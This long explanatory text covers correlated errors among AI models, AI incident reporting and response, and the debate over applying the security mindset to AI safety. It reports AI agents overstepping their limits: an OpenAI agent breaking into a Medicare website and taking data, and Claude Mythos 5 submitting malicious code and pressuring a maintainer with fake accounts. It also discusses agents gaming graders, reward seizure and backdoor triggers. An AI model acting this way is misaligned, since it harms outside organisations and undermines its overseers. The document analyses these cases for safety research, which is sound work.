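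Copies of one model can interfere with each other because they make similar choices. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. The agents had the same information and could not see one another's choices. When they all chose the larger service, they completed six jobs and left the smaller service idle. If each had chosen the larger service with 81 per cent probability, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average. A coordinator could have raised the total to eight by sending two agents to the smaller service.

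### Does using several models buy independence?

Companies often ask one model to check another's work, or ask several and take a vote. This helps only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each accept a false statement with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both accept it is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false statement 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 per cent, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it further, to 6.8 per cent.

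Those two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, in which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Choosing a checker from a different company therefore helped little by itself, and choosing a more accurate one mattered more.

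In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. They treated each group of n models as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors.

| Group | Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
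| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Small open models, Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies provided little more independent evidence than one judge. Adding weaker models made the group more independent but introduced more mistakes, so on this test the larger group's vote was less accurate than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test about safety, the mixed group did best. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that another panel of nine models provided only as much independent evidence as 2.2 judges, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items.

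Voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A system that picks one of their answers could therefore have been right on at most 94.8 per cent of the problems. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3 per cent, so this method underestimates how often all the models fail together. With only 17 such failures, the true rate at which they all fail could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

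A majority vote can also fail when some of the models answer correctly. On the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

The results for software are more encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) found that voting among three or five AI-written programs gave a little over 40 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 per cent when the programs came from a single model. When Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 missile experiment with AI, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs had no failures in a million tests. Using different models made these systems more reliable, though their failures were far from independent.

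A second provider is most useful during an outage, because a company can switch its chatbot to another model even if both models make the same mistakes. The switch will fail if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company and that company is down. A business checking a model's answers will often gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another model. A calculator can check a sum and a lawyer can look up the statute, and neither has to rely on what the model learned in training.

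## Reporting and responding to AI incidents

When an AI system does harm, someone has to notice, stop it and warn others who may be exposed. Computer networks have had organisations for this since CERT/CC opened in 1988. Since 2023, several bodies have tried to do something similar for *AI incidents*, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through attack, misuse or malfunction. These efforts faced serious tests in summer 2026, when AI agents broke into or attacked systems whose owners had no part in the agents' work.

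### Teams and manuals

The closest equivalent to CERT/CC is the AI Security Incident Response Team, which the Software Engineering Institute, also home to CERT/CC, announced in November 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team analyses attacks on AI systems, helps respond to them and studies how to reduce vulnerabilities. Anyone who discovers an attack or a vulnerability can report it through CERT/CC's web form.

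The announcement said the team would cover "all sorts of AI systems", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* described the team in 2024 as concentrating on systems that defence and national security organisations use. After six months, the team's leaders thought existing security procedures were a good basis for the work. They also found that AI systems were harder to diagnose than ordinary software and that the tools for finding flaws in them were not ready. One leader, Lauren McIlvenny, expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

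In January 2025 CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, published a voluntary playbook for companies and agencies to share information about attacks on AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the playbook's definition of an incident, which covers events that unlawfully endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on them. That includes the theft of a model, but not a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice when no attacker is involved.

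*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a manual from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, takes company security teams through preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review. It recommends that a company first list all the models it uses and decide who may switch one off. In the sample division of duties, an AI engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. The company can then return to an earlier version of the model while staff look for the cause. The manual helps a single company prepare, but other companies would need a separate warning that the same attack may be coming.

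The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, does some of that work and so resembles FIRST. It runs a system for sharing information about threats involving the most advanced models. According to the programme for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, argued there that people confuse information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so risk building systems poorly suited to their purpose.

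The US government had told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to bring AI into the standards that response teams follow. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI, such as tampering with a model's training data. The other would develop recommendations for handling misuse and malfunction, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon or a model encouraging self-harm, with a focus on national security and public safety.

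Some incidents belong in both workstreams. If an AI agent breaks into a government website while doing research, the agent's developer has a malfunction to investigate, and the agency that runs the website has suffered a cyberattack. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) noted that AI can also be the attacker's tool, which the definition in CISA's playbook leaves out. He asked what guidance would help response teams when only the attacker uses AI. NIST's current guide does not assume that defenders use AI.

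### Reproducing a failure

In the library example, an overlong name triggers the flaw every time. A responder can repeat the attack, find the faulty line, patch it and try the attack again to check that it fails. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next. Microsoft warns response teams that a single successful test therefore cannot confirm a repair.

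Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in answer to 1 in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. If users make a million such requests a day, about 1,000 of them get dangerous advice. Someone who tests 1,000 such requests still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.999^1,000), and needs to test about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If the company then changes the model and wants similar confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

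An agent's behaviour also depends on the web pages, files and tools it encounters, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the NIST workshop that investigators need enough information to reconstruct these conditions, and that companies must arrange to record it before an incident. But many AI systems keep few records to protect users' privacy. Microsoft advises companies to settle that conflict in advance, because doing so is harder during an emergency.

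### Causes and repairs

A programmer can often trace a software flaw to one line of code or one borrowed component, but an AI failure may come from bad training data, another company's model, or the surrounding code. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may be impossible to prove which of these caused a failure. Several may also have contributed, so Microsoft tells responders not to wait for a single cause before acting.

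Microsoft repairs such failures in three stages. In the first hour, staff try to reduce the harm by blocking known bad requests or restricting access. Over the next day, they look for similar cases, which may number in the thousands, and widen the restrictions. In the third stage, they change the model or the filters around it and keep watching in case the problem returns. Blocking known requests works only briefly because attackers can reword them.

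A company that runs a model on its own servers can also block suspicious users, limit how often people use the model, disable some of its abilities and, as a last resort, shut it down (Tech Policy Press, 2024). It loses most of these options once it publishes the model for anyone to download. A software vendor has a similar problem with customers who do not install patches, but it can at least offer them a patch that removes the flaw, while the developer of a published model may have no complete repair.

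### Why vulnerability catalogues fit AI badly

The CVE list works well when a flaw belongs to a particular program and a patch removes it. Bieringer and his colleagues doubt that the same approach would work for AI, mainly because so many weaknesses affect almost every model. Defenders would learn little from a catalogue entry stating that altered input can fool a certain model. They would learn more from a record of which weaknesses attackers actually use.

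The harm also depends on where people use the model. If an attacker makes an image-recognition system confuse red and green, a supermarket checkout may charge for the wrong apples, but a self-driving car may run a red light. A catalogue entry would therefore need to describe the product as well as the model. Many companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders cannot easily check a report. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the same weakness on a public model, though this works only if investigators have identified the cause correctly.

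Coordinated disclosure is difficult for similar reasons. In 2008 Kaminsky kept the DNS flaw secret while vendors prepared a patch, but delaying disclosure achieves less if nobody knows how to fix the flaw. Bieringer and his colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers can test and strengthen their systems against them. A batch could also help attackers, especially against models whose developers don't use it.

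Existing collections of AI incidents are a poor substitute for a shared reporting system. Bieringer and his colleagues examined nine, of which only three took reports directly and only one used anonymous reports. Most relied on published research and news articles. Violet Turri, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, told the NIST workshop that second-hand accounts often omit the technical details that would help other engineers prevent a repeat.

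The paper goes too far when it concludes that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Robert Saul, who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the same workshop that AI needs the usual planning cycle, applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Ordinary programs surround every model, and flaws in those programs can have CVE numbers and patches like any others. The paper's own example is a flaw in TensorFlow, a widely used set of tools for building AI. The paper's objections are much stronger for flaws in how a model behaves.

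### Flaws that outsiders find

Outside researchers find many software vulnerabilities, and most large vendors have a way to receive their reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued that AI companies had much weaker arrangements. Researchers who test a model's safeguards may lose their accounts for breaking the company's terms of use, or may fear a lawsuit. Companies that invite reports often want only those about conventional security flaws, which excludes reports of a model giving dangerous advice.

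Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body to pass reports on. The central body matters because one attack can work on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it only to the company whose model they tested leaves the others exposed.

Such a body would need the trust of companies that compete with one another. Bieringer and colleagues want it to be independent and regularly audited. It would check claims, keep sensitive details private and give researchers access to summaries. They advise against leaving the job to one government, noting that the CVE list nearly lost its funding in 2025.

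### Legal duties in California and the European Union

In 2026, laws in California and the European Union required developers of the most advanced AI models to report some incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January. The EU's AI Act has required reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

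| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
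| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | The law requires no publication of reports |

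A voluntary European code of practice sets more precise deadlines. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, which takes effect later, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some hiring software.

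California's clause on deception is the only one in the table that doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Other near misses mostly fall outside both laws. Bieringer and his colleagues criticise the European duty for defining incidents by their harm rather than by how an attack worked. An attacker could take complete control of a model without hurting anyone, and other developers would want to know how.

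Both deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may discover an incident months after it happens and still report it on time.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI went further than these laws in one respect by publishing near misses. On 16 September 2026 it released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such cases. By 16 October it had published 19 reports. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the incidents took place in May or June, with the earliest in January and the latest on 6 October.

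OpenAI had often learned of the incidents late. Four of those it published that week had taken place in June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment with somebody else's cryptocurrency, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

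These agents were working in tests or training, where OpenAI used other models to grade their work. The automatic grader in the hospital case accepted some of the resulting answers and rejected others. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has suggested that graders sometimes reward successful cheating because they fail to detect it, which makes agents more likely to cheat again. He offered this as an explanation for an earlier case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. If he is right, a grader that misses an incident during training delays the response and also makes another incident more likely.

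OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity. These steps did not require a full explanation of the agents' behaviour, and they should make similar incidents less likely.

The 19 reports show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. If OpenAI searched its records harder than its competitors, it could find more incidents even if its models behaved better. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, argued at the NIST workshop that isolated incidents reveal little about the chance of another. To estimate that chance, people would also need to know how many tasks the agents had attempted and what share of those tasks OpenAI had checked.

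### The Medicare breach

One of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal task and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

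The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used these documents.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
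| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the website had a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach was public | 97 |

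OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. That scale explains some of the delay. If a monitoring program wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check them.

OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days after making its internal record, a delay that the scale of the review does not explain. The company sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Information Age found that officials then worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did.

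The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

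Neither reporting law would have sped this up much. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report there. The European code's five-day deadline might have applied if the website had belonged to a European agency and the breach had counted as serious. In that case, if OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due by 17 August. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, and neither the AI Act nor California's law requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into.

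A team at an outside company, Asymmetric Security, then spent 48 hours searching public data for signs that the agents had been active elsewhere. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) reported that agents had probed other websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Probing a website does not mean breaking into it, but some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. OpenAI's own records might show whether they did.

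### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July but disclosed it much faster. Its security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July, and it published a report on 4 August. AISI had checked 122 attempts by several models at one hacking exercise and found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of them.

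AISI counted 19 such actions, which are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The code did not get into the project, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

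AISI accepted part of the blame. It had connected the test to the internet and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, so the test is a poor guide to how often the public version of Mythos 5 would do this. AISI was probably able to respond so quickly because it ran the test itself, had the records and was watching the traffic, whereas Services Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it that anything had happened.

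In October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation into why the model had behaved this way. AISI's researchers replayed the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

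This case shows why the cause of a model's behaviour is hard to identify. The model's written reasoning suggests an innocent explanation, that it believed the targets were not real, but its answers to direct questions contradict that. The researchers could repeat the behaviour many times without learning for certain what produced it. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

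AISI has also strengthened the barriers around its tests and improved its monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. Such an environment protects outsiders even if nobody ever explains why Mythos 5 attacked.

### The missing functions

In the Medicare case, senior officials learned of the breach after 92 days. The largest delay came before anyone knew there was an incident, as 54 of those days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded it. An outside response team could not have shortened that period without access to OpenAI's records or a report from the agency. In 1988, system managers noticed the worm because their computers slowed down, but an agent that quietly copies files may leave no sign that its victim would notice. Developers therefore have to do much of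 the detection.

Communication failed for the next 38 days. OpenAI knew which agency its agent had broken into, but there was no established channel for getting the warning to someone who would act on it immediately. CERT/CC solved this problem for networks by being easy to reach at any hour. AI developers could tell the national response team in the victim's country, which would know whom to call and could alert other agencies at the same time, so they do not need a new institution to pass on these warnings.

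The victim also needed someone independent to establish what the agent had done. Services Australia could examine its own website, but it had to rely on OpenAI to describe the agent's actions, including the assurance about patients' records. Asymmetric Security was independent but had only public data. An investigator with a legal right to see the developer's records could have checked OpenAI's assurance and looked for other victims. CERT/CC never had such powers, so copying it would not be enough.

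Nobody keeps a complete record of such incidents across companies either. OpenAI chooses which of its cases to publish, and AISI published its report because the incident happened in its own test. Turri recommended a US government database with mandatory reporting and a confidential way to submit cases. The database would be more useful if it included near misses, since an unsuccessful attack on one project can warn the maintainers of others.

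Companies that aren't required to report incidents have good reasons not to. Geer told Congress in 2007 that a company's lawyers would block reports of attacks on it because other companies would get most of the benefit. An AI developer's lawyers have an even stronger reason to object, because the report may describe a break-in by the developer's own AI agent and give the victim grounds to sue.

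## How AI safety researchers took up security thinking, and the objections

AI developers can learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong. Some AI safety researchers have also turned to computer security for ways to find failures in advance. They borrowed practices, such as hiring people to attack a system before its release, and the security mindset, which is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. The practices spread widely, but researchers still disagree about whether the mindset suits AI.

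### An essay about ants

The term became popular through Schneier's (2008) essay *The Security Mindset*, about a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would post live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how to make them fail, and he thought this habit was harder to teach than cryptography. A student on a university course that tried to teach it noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after asking only for her surname.

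Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly prepare for accidents such as floods and lightning, not for deliberate attacks.

The computer scientist Ed Felten responded in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's CITP. He described companies that sent customers email from a made-up address at donotreply.com and assumed that any replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Felten advised fixing such oddities without first working out how they could do harm, because this protects even people who would not have thought of the attack.

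### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that keeping an AI system under control and securing it against attackers were basically the same problem. He expected failures of control to show up first as security problems, because outsiders would search for situations in which the system misbehaved. He also thought more people would take the problem seriously if it was described as security, which sounded less exotic.

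Other researchers pointed out gaps in the comparison. An AI system might misbehave only when its input contained a particular password. Outsiders attacking the system would be unlikely to guess the password and expose the fault, but the system itself might be able to produce it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked how testers could find the flaws that an AI smarter than them would find. Christiano hoped that defences would only have to withstand opponents no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai doubted that this made the problem any easier.

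Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more interested in how security specialists reason. His fictional dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), describes a programmer who imagines a thief reading a file of passwords. The programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. Yudkowsky called this "ordinary paranoia" because it blocks one imagined attack at a time. A better designer notices that this defence depends on nobody finding the key, and removes that dependence. The computer can store a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. It can then check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

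The paranoid programmer might instead hide seven keys in seven places. If a thief had a 10 per cent chance of finding each key and the chances were independent, his chance of finding all seven would be one in 10 million. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the thief can read the whole disk directly, his chance of getting every key is at least 1 per cent, however many keys there are.

Even a mathematical proof can depend on a bad assumption. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* describes a builder who proves that a program answers every password guess with only a yes or a no. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with a correct first letter. For a password of 20 lower-case letters, an attacker who can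 measure the delays needs at most 520 different guesses (20 × 26) instead of up to 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28. He may have to repeat each guess many times to get a clear measurement.

Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to become much more capable overnight, while its operators slept, he replied that the design should not depend on anyone's guess. The system could measure its own progress and stop after a set amount until a person had checked it. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his second dialogue that year, he warned that people building a very new kind of system have no established practices to look up.

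### What the laboratories adopted

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) focused more on practices. It recommended adopting methods from computer security, and singled out *red teaming*, in which specialists deliberately attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. It also discussed whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting flaws confidentially, and whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing dangerous results. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, later helped found Anthropic, where they could introduce these practices.

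In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would have their models red-teamed before release, protect unreleased models from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. Some of the main proposals of 2018 have since fared better than others.

| Proposal in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Routine at the leading laboratories; government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also attack models |
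| Confidential reporting of flaws | CERT/CC accepts reports about AI, but companies' own schemes have often covered only conventional security flaws |
| Delaying dangerous results | Anthropic showed its lattice attack to cryptographers two weeks before publication; AI companies reported other discoveries privately to the US government |
| Letting people use a model without giving them a copy | Common for the strongest models, though some developers publish theirs for anyone to download |

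Some laboratories also prepare for the possibility that their own training will fail. Google DeepMind, for example, wants to use monitoring and restricted access to limit the harm if a model turns out to have goals its developers did not intend.

Coordinated disclosure is useful only if the developer repairs the flaw, which is harder for a model than for ordinary software. In May 2026 testers reported that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every subject tested. An attack published against the previous version still worked without changes.

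A thorough red team can miss flaws too. If a model has 20 serious flaws and the team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only about 12 per cent (0.9^20), and an attacker needs just one. Software companies had the same problem. According to a passage in Schneier's *On AI Security* (2026), over 30 years they moved from attacking finished programs to examining the code and design, and then to standards for how a company develops software. The passage predicts that AI will follow a similar path but that there will still be no "security meter" to measure how safe a model is, even when its developer can show that it followed a good process.

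AI safety and computer security have drawn closer. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, an essay by a specialist in attacks on machine learning, reports that in 2021 people who built models expected such attacks to stay irrelevant for a long time. By 2026 the attacks were part of the safety debate. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, treats safety and security together because AI systems can misbehave badly without being attacked, and attackers can also steer them with carefully made inputs.

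### Why ordinary testing can mislead

The best argument for bringing the security mindset into AI safety applies even if the AI is not hostile. An attacker can break into the library program, though random noise almost never would, because he selects inputs for their effect. In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky argued that this selection matters more than the attacker, so any process that searches hard for a particular result could find the same inputs.

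Suppose an AI system proposes plans and a scoring program rates them. One plan in a million gets a top score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program, without doing the job. Testers who check 1,000 plans at random have a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing such a plan. A weak system that compares 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score will also choose such a plan about 0.1 per cent of the time. A stronger system that compares 10 million plans is almost certain to choose one. Both systems have the same aims, but the stronger one searches more plans, so good behaviour from the weak system is weak evidence that the stronger one will behave well.

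Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is an extreme case. AIXI chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward, and Hutter imagined that its creators would control the reward. His student Nick Hay saw that AIXI could get more by seizing control of the reward signal. *AI safety mindset* stresses that AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition specifies, not malfunctioning.

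Developers often use one AI system to train or check another, which creates the same opening. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI systems' resistance to inputs chosen to make them fail will probably keep lagging behind their average performance. A system in training may therefore learn to exploit the one that grades it. The essay subjectively rates this risk as high when the system earns rewards from a learned grader, but low to medium when it only imitates examples, because it then gains little by fooling another system. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, similarly argued in the Alignment Newsletter that any measure standing in for a real goal has to withstand a system that is trying to maximise it.

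Defenders of learned graders reply that people can correct the grader each time the system finds a mistake in it, so a weak grader means more work for people but does not make the method fail. This is a good answer as long as people notice the mistakes, which OpenAI was slow to do in cases such as the one involving hospital data.

### Is there an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that training an AI involves no adversary. A security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The mathematics of training does not adapt in this way, so a method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so. Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution.

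That depends on how many systems people build and how bad the failures are. If each of 50 independently trained systems has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 39 per cent. That risk might be acceptable if the failures are mild and developers can withdraw the system, but not if a single failure would cause a catastrophe.

Pope also thought machine learning was too unlike security for security specialists' intuitions to carry over. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model usually does little damage, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic method can ruin it. He accepted that users attack models, but observed that ChatGPT was not trying to break its own rules. He argued that people can also behave badly under torture or starvation, and nobody concludes from this that everyone has bad values. In his view, the important question is whether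 a person or an AI system tries to avoid such situations.

In reply, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* points out that developers choose a training method based on their beliefs about the data and how the system learns. If one of those beliefs is false, a system more capable than its developers may discover this and act on the truth, while the developers need it to act as if the belief were true. They would then be safer with a less capable system, just as a defender is safer against a less capable attacker. The argument shows why mistaken assumptions could be dangerous, but not how often developers make mistakes that serious.

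Yudkowsky and Pope are closer on this point than their tone suggests. *AI safety mindset* accepts that the AI should not be an adversary "if everything goes right", and its first line of defence is an AI that does not want to do harm. Pope agreed that a badly trained AI could become an adversary, but he thought this was fairly easy to avoid, while Yudkowsky thought it was extremely hard.

Events since 2023 have weakened Pope's observation about ChatGPT more than his argument about training. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into or attacked outside systems while carrying out tasks, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. Developers therefore have good reason to design the systems around a capable agent as if it might attack. The incidents do not show that training usually produces hostile goals, and the investigators of the British test could not determine why the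 model attacked.

### What counts as a breach

When a thief takes money from someone's bank account, everyone agrees that the bank's security has failed. The bank also knows roughly what it is defending against, which Geer's testimony called "sentient opponents". It is much less clear what counts as a failure when an AI system gives slightly slanted advice to millions of people. Dai raised this problem with Christiano in 2016. Red teams need someone to tell them which results are catastrophic, and people may not recognise some of them. Christiano conceded that working out in detail what people value did not closely resemble the security problems of the time.

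The comparison is therefore most useful where people can write down what a system must never do, such as enter another organisation's computers. Security methods can test a rule like that, but they are much less help in deciding what good advice would be.

Critics also say that AI safety researchers have adopted the suspicion common in computer security but not its standard of proof. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* argues that security specialists give credit for a possible failure only when someone shows that it can happen. A working exploit can force a reluctant company to act, while people may largely ignore a real flaw that is very hard to exploit. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. *Resources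 for Chapter 10*, on the book's supporting website, does discuss how much historical comparisons can teach.

Security specialists do not always wait for an exploit before acting, however. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, treat any bug that could crash it as a security hole, because a crash proves that they have misunderstood their own code. Daniel J. Bernstein added random ports to his DNS program years before Kaminsky found the attack they would block. Both precautions took little effort compared with the possible harm. The critics' standard makes more sense for drastic measures, such as halting the development of a technology, where acting on a wrong warning would do great harm. Researchers can now demonstrate AI agents breaking rules and attacking outsiders, so that part of the case no longer depends on analogy. Nobody has demonstrated the larger claim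 that such behaviour would lead to human extinction.

### Learning from failure

Computer security has improved largely through its failures. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor writes a patch and other programmers learn to avoid the mistake. Many insecure programs need only a small change to become secure, so repairs are often quick. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* discusses the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, that developers can fix AI's flaws in the same way, as they appear.

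Learning from failures works only if people survive each one and can still make the repair. Suppose developers need to see 100 failures before they understand a new kind of system. If one failure in 500 is irreversible, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of those 100 will be.

Optimists think each dangerous tendency will appear first in a system too weak to do great damage, giving developers time to learn from it. Sceptics answer that a weak system may not show the tendency, while a strong one may hide it until developers can no longer stop it. The incidents of 2026 partly support the optimists, because agents misbehaved, did limited harm and led developers to tighten their controls. But those agents made little effort to stay hidden for long, so the incidents are weak evidence about a system that tries to conceal its behaviour over a long period.

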